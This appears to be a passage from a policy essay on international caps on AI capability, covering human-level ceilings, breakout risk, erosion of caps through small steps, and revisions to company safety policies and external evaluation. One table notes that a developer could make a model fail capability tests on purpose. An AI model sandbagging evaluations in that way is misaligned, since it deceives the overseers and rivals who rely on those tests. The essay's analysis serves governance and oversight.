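AI is also very uneven. It has recently proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Yet in tests by Kinniment and colleagues, the best public models still fail about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. If the cap forbids AI from beating the best humans in *any* field, developers have already broken it. But a model could far surpass people at cyberattacks and AI research and still comply with a cap that only forbids beating them in *every* field, as long as the best novelists still wrote better novels.

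Averaging scores across fields would not solve this. Suppose 100 represents the best human in each of ten fields. A model that scored 300 in two of them and 50 in the other eight would average exactly 100. The calculation also assumes that a score of 300 has a definite meaning. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which one more unit always means the same increase.

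That objection is more serious for a speed limit, which requires measuring how much a model has improved, than for a ceiling, which only requires judging whether a model beats a person at a task. Negotiators could therefore set separate ceilings for the most dangerous abilities, such as AI research and cyberattacks. This would probably work better than a general ceiling, but they would have to argue about each one, which a single well-known limit was supposed to avoid.

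### Would AI that imitates people stop near human level?

Rivals could more easily keep a limit at human-level capability if AI progress tended to stop there by itself, as it might with some designs. A language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. A system that learned only to reproduce experts' reasoning would have no examples of anything better, so its progress might slow as it approached their level.

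Even an AI system that only imitated experts could outperform any one of them. Suppose 11 experts each answer a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and make their mistakes independently. A system that learned to give their most common answer would be right about 92% of the time. It could also combine knowledge from more fields than any one person could master.

Developers now train models with reinforcement learning as well as imitation. They can reward any answer that works, even one a person would not have thought of, so human ability does not limit what the models can learn. A cap could forbid such training, but the permitted models would be much less useful, and inspectors would need to see how companies train them.

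### A million experts are more than one expert

A limit on what one system can do doesn't restrict how fast it runs or how many copies exist. Kokotajlo imagines a billion human-level AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed. Each could do a year of one person's work in under four days, and together they would do 100 billion researcher-years of work every year.

Progress would not speed up in proportion to the number of copies, since they would compete for computing power to run experiments. In Tadepalli's model, described earlier, 100 times as much research labor with the same computing power for experiments makes software progress about 13 times as fast. That would still be far faster than any human research team could manage, even though no single AI would exceed human level.

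Plan A therefore limits quantity as well. In its scenario, the US can have at most 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100 chips in 2032. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that the robot limit will be the hardest part to negotiate because there is no obvious compromise between the US and China. Equal limits per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the US would object to limits based on how many robots each country already has. The two countries would also have to agree on what counts as a robot.

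### The danger of stopping near human level

An AI as capable as the best human researchers can do AI research, so a breakout from that level could be very fast. The table compares different ceilings using Gan's assumption that research is ten times as fast at the top of the capability scale as at the bottom. For an advance that takes 12 months from the bottom, the second column shows how long it would take from each ceiling with the same computing power. The third column shows the chance of a catastrophe on the way up if development runs at full speed.

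| Ceiling on the scale | Months for the same advance | Chance of catastrophe before reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (automates engineering) | 12 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 6.7 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 2.1 | 52% |
| 1 (surpasses top scientists) | 1.2 | 75% |

The 75% figure comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the upper half of the scale. On those assumptions, most of the danger comes before development reaches the ceiling, so human level is not safely below it. Plan A would raise capabilities more slowly and under inspection, which should reduce the danger. In the AI Futures Project's example, a rule that capped each company's estimated risk lowers the 75% to about 40%. Gan also considers a lower total of 25%, in which case stopping halfway up the scale would carry a risk of about 7%.

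A secret project with few chips would take longer. Under Gan's square-root rule, a project with the 1.5% of a country's chips that Plan A's inspectors might miss would work about 12% as fast as one with all of them. It would need about ten months to make the advance in the table if it started from the top-expert level, and about eight years if it started from the bottom. Both estimates assume the project already had a model at the ceiling, which is plausible because Plan A would publish training methods.

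The permitted AIs could greatly help a secret project, but using them inside monitored data centers would risk exposure. According to a comment in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a secret team also probably wouldn't suddenly discover a design that works with far less computing power, since such leaps seem to be rare. But no team has ever had billions of expert AIs looking for such designs.

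Expert-level AI might also make a cap easier to enforce. Plan A's scenario includes reliable lie detection by 2037, so a government that refused to let its officials take a test would attract suspicion. The LessWrong review puts the chance that lie detection arrives in time at about 70%. But Plan A would reach its ceiling in 2035, so the cap would have to last without lie detection until the technology arrived.

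A ceiling halfway up Gan's scale would leave rivals about three times as long to respond to a breakout as a ceiling at the top. But nothing marks the halfway point, so a negotiator who proposed it would struggle to explain why the limit shouldn't be slightly higher.

### Other places to draw the line

Human level has several competitors, each with different weaknesses.

| Limit | How clearly it stands out | How a rival could check it | Distance from danger |
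|---|---|---|---|
| Human level | Familiar, but with several meanings | Tests, which a developer could make a model fail on purpose | Small, because AI can automate AI research there |
| No full recursive self-improvement | Clear as an idea, but "full" is the end of a scale | Access to a company's internal research | Small if nearly full automation is allowed |
| No superintelligence | Simple, though people define the word differently | Hard to test directly before someone builds it | None without an earlier limit |
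| A round number for training computation | Several round numbers compete | Chip counts and power use | Shrinks as methods improve |
| No new frontier training | Very clear, because it keeps the present situation | Chip counts and inspections | The largest |

Kaplan says AI developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. A limit as simple as "no gas" would ban any use of AI in AI research, but companies have long used it there. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that by May, Claude had written 80% of the code merged at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. A ban on only *full* self-improvement would still allow AI to do 99% of the work.

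Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power, with outside evaluators monitoring these figures. This is a useful start, but even evaluators with good access may struggle to tell whether a company has exceeded a limit. METR found that much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

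Anthropic's own threshold shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has passed a limit. The company has a safety policy that applies when AI doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met this threshold, judging by its overall progress and what it expected of future models. A document about its newest model, dated one day earlier, said that this model probably had not. Both statements can be true, but a rival trying to decide whether Anthropic had broken an agreement would have grounds to argue either way.

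A waiting period before a company uses a new model for research would be easier to define, but it has no natural length. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said Anthropic's 14-day wait could grow. Häggström assumes six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks, while the 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei wants the law to require could add a year to 18 months.

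The share of computing power that goes to capability research may be easier to check. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which pacing lowers this share from 66% to 20%. They think careful audits could keep the error to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. But 20% is one of many possible limits, and someone would have to decide which research improves capabilities.

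A ban on superintelligence would be easy to explain to the public, but the White House already uses the word "superintelligence" for AI of every kind. The ban would also have to apply before a superintelligence exists, because a test that detected one would come too late. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore sets a limit of 10²⁴ operations.

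Negotiators could set a limit of this kind at any of at least three round numbers, each allowing ten times as much computation as the one below it. American regulators have used 10²⁶, and Anthropic recommends 10²⁵. Schelling found that bargainers are strongly drawn to round numbers, which seems to favor such a limit but doesn't determine which number they would choose.

A ban on all new frontier training would preserve the status quo, which Schelling also found attractive to bargainers. It would stop development furthest from danger, but it would also give up the most benefits. Amodei, for example, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The ban might not stay simple either. The halt that the AI Futures Project considers as an alternative to Plan A relies on AI research becoming as taboo as human cloning. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts much more conflict over AI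 research than over cloning, because the boundary between legitimate and forbidden research would be fuzzy.

The best limit may therefore need two parts. Rivals could prohibit superintelligence, a simple rule that everyone understands, and enforce it by setting measurable limits on computation and automated research well below that level. Human-level capability is a poor outer limit because it seems to offer a margin of safety that it may not provide.

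The rivals' choice of limit may depend partly on who proposes one first. In one of Schelling's puzzles, two players win a prize only if they choose the same letter. Once somebody proposes R, it becomes the obvious choice, even for a player who would have preferred another letter. A government could likewise announce a limit without waiting for its rival's consent. This works best if nobody makes a competing proposal, but people have already proposed many limits on AI.

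A focal point can also favor one side. A common ceiling would let China catch up, while a freeze now would preserve the American lead. Schelling thought rivals might accept an unequal outcome if it was the only one each could expect the other to accept, but only if both preferred it to no agreement.

### What a clear line can and cannot do

In an assurance game, keeping the cap and racing are both equilibria, and a focal point can help the rivals settle on the cap. In ikaxas's version, each rival needed to be 81% confident that the other would keep the cap when the risk of catastrophe was 12%, but only 44% confident when the risk was 20%.

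Suppose a government is 95% sure that its rival intends to comply with a human-level limit, but thinks the rival is equally likely to take "human" to mean the average person, an expert or the best person in every field. If the government means the average person, it is only 32% confident that its rival will stay below that level, so it races at either level of risk. If it were 95% sure that both sides understood the limit the same way, its confidence would be 90%, and it would keep the cap at either level of risk.

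A focal point does not remove the temptation to cheat in a prisoner's dilemma. In the running example, a party that breaches the cap gains 0.7 (T minus C) however clear the line is. A passage in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* describes even a limit as clear as "no gas" as enforceable only by the threat of using gas in return.

A clear limit can make such a threat more effective, though. In the running example, deterring a breach requires at least a 32% chance of a timely response. Suppose monitoring would uncover 40% of breaches in time, and the injured side would respond whenever it recognized one. If the limit were so vague that the injured side recognized only 70% of the uncovered breaches, the chance of a response would be 28%, and cheating would be worthwhile. If a clearer limit raised that share to 90%, the chance would be 36%,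 enough to deter a breach.

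## How can a cap wear away without an open breach?

A party that wants more freedom than a cap allows can ask for an exemption, read a rule generously, or go slightly over a limit and see what happens, all without openly breaking the cap. If its rival complains but does nothing, the new behavior becomes normal and the party can try again. Strategists call this salami tactics, because one side takes a thin slice at a time.

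### Why a rival tolerates small steps

In the running example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each party and a race is worth 1.0. Suppose one party relaxes its compliance in a way that lowers the rival's payoff by 0.1. The rival could end the agreement, but that would lower its payoff by 1.5 instead, so it tolerates the step. The same reasoning applies to the next step, and after fifteen such steps the rival has lost everything it gained from the cap.

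A full breach would lower a complying rival's payoff by 1.9 (C minus S) and raise the breacher's by 0.7. If small relaxations of the cap have effects in the same proportion, each one raises the payoff of the party that makes it by about 0.04.

| Steps taken by one party | Payoff to that party | Payoff to the complying rival | Rival's payoff if it ends the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
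| 1 | 2.54 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.87 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 3.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After 15 steps, the party relaxing the cap has gained 79% of what it would have gained from a full breach, without ever facing a race.

Foresight doesn't help the rival much. Even if it could predict all 15 steps, it would get more than 1.0 every year until the last one, so it would still do better to wait than to end the cap at once. The rival does worse if the steps also build a lasting lead. If each step took 0.02 off what the rival would get from a later race, the rival would tolerate 18 steps and end up with 0.7, less than if it had raced at the start.

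A valuable cap is therefore harder to break openly but easier to wear down. A rival that gained only 0.3 from the cap would tolerate just three steps.

The cap may well collapse before the fifteenth step, because the rival is more tempted to cheat as the cap becomes worth less to it. At first it would attempt a secret breakout only if the chance of success were above 68%. Assuming a successful breakout is still worth 3.2, that threshold falls to 45% after five steps and 23% after ten. If the parties do only the minimum monitoring in Gan's model, a breakout has a 68% chance of success, so a single step makes cheating worthwhile. To outsiders, this would look like a sudden breach by the party that had been complying.

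### Four ways to loosen a cap

Exemptions are the most obvious way a cap can wear away. A government might exempt its armed forces because it can't let a rival inspect secret work, or a company might exempt models that it uses only internally. Even a small exemption can allow a lot of research. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, a program with 5% of a country's chips would run at 22% of full speed, and one with 10% would run at 32%.

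Some exemptions are sensible. During Anthropic's 14-day wait, its staff may still use a new model for safety and security work, as Parekh notes. Without that exemption, the wait would delay the work it is supposed to make time for. But a tool that finds faults in a training run can also make the next run more successful, so someone has to decide whether it counts as safety or capabilities research.

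Suppose inspectors compare a company's capability research each quarter with the quarter before and ignore increases below 5%. The company could double that research in less than four years without inspectors flagging it. Comparing each result with the level when the parties signed would prevent this, but tests go out of date, and a new one may have no result from that day. A party can also weaken the cap by redefining the tests.

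A cap can also wear away when one government matches something its rival has reportedly done. For example, it may hear that the rival has exempted a military laboratory and exempt one of its own. Even if the report was false, the rival now has a real exemption to respond to.

Finally, permitted improvements can add up to a forbidden capability. A cap might forbid any system that doubles the pace of research. Four changes that each make research 20% faster would together exceed that limit, making research 2.07 times as fast, though none would come close to it alone. The developer might have made each change to serve its customers more cheaply.

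### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

No two states have agreed to cap AI capabilities, so the closest evidence comes from limits that AI companies have set for themselves. These show how a developer treats its own limits as they begin to restrict it. They differ from a mutual cap because no rival signed them or loses anything directly when a company loosens them.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company defined capability levels and the protections each would require. It committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

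Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped that promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. In place of the fixed levels, Anthropic now aims to make a "strong argument" that it has controlled each major risk. It also publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

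Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others released systems with weak protections, the world could become less safe. It also pointed out that governments had been slow to act, that tests often left unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. For example, the RAND Corporation had judged that protecting a model's weights from the most capable states was not yet possible and would need help from national security agencies. Earlier versions of the policy had warned that Anthropic might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

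The running example supports part of this argument. A party that keeps restraining itself while its rival races gets 0.6, but would get 1.0 by racing too. Rivals therefore had little reason to believe an unconditional promise to pause, and Anthropic was arguably more honest when it withdrew the promise than when it made it.

Critics object to what replaced the promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic decides for itself whether its argument is strong enough, and that a company can always persuade itself if enough money is at stake. He adds that Anthropic commits to the standard only while it is ahead. If competitors have strong protections, it promises to match them. The policy's summary leaves out the case he considers most likely, in which a close competitor has weaker protections. The old promise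 also gave Anthropic a reason to keep the practical ability to pause, and he fears that it will now lose that ability.

The new policy is stricter in one respect. If Anthropic goes ahead with a model largely because other developers' models are already as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, must both approve the risk report. Mowshowitz welcomes this but would require their approval for every large increase in capability.

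The revisions since February fit the pattern of erosion by small steps better than the February change itself, which was too large and too public to count. The policy had reached Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by July 8, only 19 weeks after that change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for two of the most important dangers, automating AI research and developing new biological and chemical weapons.

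In version 3.0, the research threshold was a system that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 average pace into one year. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says the August definitions replaced simple statements with more detailed ones. More detail can make a threshold stricter as easily as looser, so the changes don't prove erosion. But if a rival state rewrote its definitions just as its models approached the thresholds, few governments would assume it was only trying to be precise.

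The evidence for a test can be as open to dispute as its wording. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic's argument left out the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. It recommended a larger sample and more finely graded answers. The counting mistake was small and could easily have been innocent, but it favored the company, and nobody outside would have found it without access to the results.

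### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

The matching problem appears in OpenAI's own rules. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

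The case for the clause is that strict safeguards on one system achieve less if people can get the same dangerous help from another. A company that kept them anyway might only lose customers to a less careful rival. But the clause could let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone.

The last condition, that a company stay more protective than its rival, prevents two companies that both follow the rule honestly from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other. Suppose both have safeguards of strength 10, and the first wrongly believes that the second has dropped to 6. The first lowers its own to 7. The second sees this real reduction and lowers its safeguards to 8, which is still more protective than the first. If the first then measures correctly, it has to go back above 8.

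A cap can wear away without an open breach because each company currently judges for itself how protective a safeguard is, with no common measure. If each honestly rated its own safeguards one point higher than its rival rated them, both could keep relaxing them, each believing it was the more careful one.

### What followed the endorsements of September 2026

On September 12, the heads of the leading American laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei published his first essay on pacing at 10 a.m., and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. At 12:30 p.m., OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, was more careful that evening, calling the direction correct but saying the details needed working through.

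None of the endorsers named a rate or a date, so their endorsements did not create a cap or commit anyone to very much. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily and said that if they didn't, he would take it as a bid to capture their regulators. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. It also reports that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centers, which is one reason not to read too much into Musk's support.

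The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators. President Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei called it only a start, while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility for safety. On the day of the signing, OpenAI also launched products meant to make its AI more persistent and independent.

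Embedded evaluators are the most concrete result so far. Altman and Amodei both promised them on September 12. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for an agreed scope of work. The four groups publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

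Evaluators inside a company are well placed to notice gradual change, because they can see exemptions and internal uses that never appear in a product. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. But bank supervisors have legal authority, while METR can only publish what it finds. A rival reading METR's public reports would also learn less than METR did, because of Anthropic's redactions.

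OpenAI has taken other steps, but none commits it to a particular pace. It had already said in August that it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. Altman has postponed selling shares to the public until the company can "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed measuring capability partly by pretraining loss, which could eventually be used to set a numerical speed limit.

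In October, Anthropic's position briefly seemed to weaken. On the day of Amodei's first essay, the company's policy chief, Sarah Heck, had called for a law with the power to block unsafe models. Politico then published a bill that the company had been circulating privately in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal court. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the companies they checked. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

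Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the bill that would have overridden some state laws. Amodei's second essay, at the end of November, was stricter on other points too. He wants companies to assess the risks before releasing a frontier model and whenever they begin training it or using it internally. The government or licensed third parties would test the models and could block internal training and releases. The other three principles are embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a new model helps to build the next one, and capability thresholds that a company could pass only with matching gains in safety. The public version was harder on Anthropic than the private one, though the leak may not have caused the change.

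Anthropic also took several steps alone, apart from the 14-day wait:

- It delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei says no security incident prompted this.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and security, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capability researchers.

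*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the rate METR measured, time horizons grow by about 30% in six weeks. The new steps are real concessions, and *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes an earlier one, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months. But Amodei calls the new steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company can drop any of them without breaking a promise. Reuters wrote that the 14-day wait, much shorter than the one he recommends for everyone, showed the pressure on AI companies from investors and the race. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the day of the essay, which suggests that investors did not expect the steps to cost much, though other news could have moved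 the price.

Amodei believes companies can raise each other's standards as well as lower them, and he calls the upward version a race to the top. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The spread of embedded evaluators from Anthropic to OpenAI fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, so it also pushes its rivals to race toward superintelligence. Practices that help a company recruit may spread this way, but a slower pace is much less likely to, because each company gains if its rivals slow down and it does not.

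### Ways to stop the erosion

A clear limit forces a party that wants to exceed it to take one large step instead of many small ones. If even the smallest violation harmed the rival by more than 1.5, the rival would do better to end the cap than to tolerate the violation, and the other party would know this. Few limits on AI are that clear, so the parties also need other defenses.

The most promising remedy is a small penalty for a small breach. The rival in the example tolerates each step because its only alternative is to end the whole agreement. A threat to respond in proportion would be much easier to believe. Each step gains the relaxing party about 0.037, so a penalty worth 0.05 would deter it if the rival imposed the penalty at least three times in four. The parties could, for example, delay the next scheduled increase in a violator's ceiling by a month.

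A rival could also respond by taking the same step, which would leave the first party 0.1 worse off. The first step would then be a mistake if the chance of a response were above 37%. But each matched pair of steps leaves both parties worse off, and after 19 pairs they are in an open race. Matching is therefore safer if each side promises to reverse its step as soon as the other does. A penalty that leaves the limit unchanged would be safer still.

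Fixed review dates make it harder to change the rules one at a time. Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes, but two states could agree to change theirs only at an annual review, by mutual consent, and to treat any other change as a breach. If the agreement lapsed unless both renewed it, a party that had taken five small steps would need its rival's approval. That party would lose 1.68 if the cap ended and the rival only 1.0, so the rival would be in a fairly strong position to demand that it reverse those steps. But a cap that may lapse next year gives both sides less reason to comply this year.

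Public reporting helps others compare a party's behavior with its original promises. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. One goal was to build an internal system as good as all the participants in its bug bounty program, which rewards people for finding weaknesses, at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters. Anthropic met this goal on October 6, almost three months early. If it had quietly made the goal easier, readers could have noticed by checking the original wording.

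Companies do sometimes publish embarrassing results. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. But the lapse had lasted 11 months, about as long as Gan's follower needs to catch up with a paused leader. Reports every few months are useful against slow erosion but would be too slow against a breakout.

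Penalties can also discourage clear public commitments. Anthropic describes the items on its safety roadmap as public goals, not commitments, and Mowshowitz wonders whether it chose the word to avoid violating new safety laws in California and New York. If a law punishes companies for breaking their promises but not for making vague ones, they have a reason to promise less. Two governments writing a cap would have to agree on the obligations before the penalties, or each might weaken the obligations to protect itself.

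### When loosening a cap helps it last

People who favor flexible limits would object that much of this treats every relaxation as a loss. A cap that was sensible when the parties signed it may later forbid harmless research or leave out a new danger. A fixed cap also becomes harder to maintain as chips and methods improve, which is partly why Plan A's ceiling rises. Supporters of Anthropic's new policy similarly argue that some of the old requirements had begun to distort the company's safety work.

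Suppose the burden of complying with a rigid cap grows by 0.2 a year for each party. Each party's gain of 1.5 from the cap would be gone in seven and a half years. If the parties met each year and dropped the restrictions that were most burdensome and least protective, the burden might grow by only 0.05 a year, and the cap could last 30 years.

This is a strong argument for changes both sides want, but it doesn't justify the steps in the first table, each of which gave one party 0.04 and took 0.1 from the other. A useful test is whether the rival would have agreed to the change if asked beforehand. A ceiling that rises for both countries at once could pass, but an exemption one country announces only after using it would probably fail, even if the rival decides it isn't worth ending the cap over.

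The flexibility in Anthropic's policy would be harder to build into a cap between states. The public has to trust Anthropic to judge when a strong argument is strong enough, and Mowshowitz's main complaint is that the policy depends almost entirely on that trust. The US and China would each have to trust the other's judgment in the same way. They could still revise a cap often, as long as both had to agree to each change.
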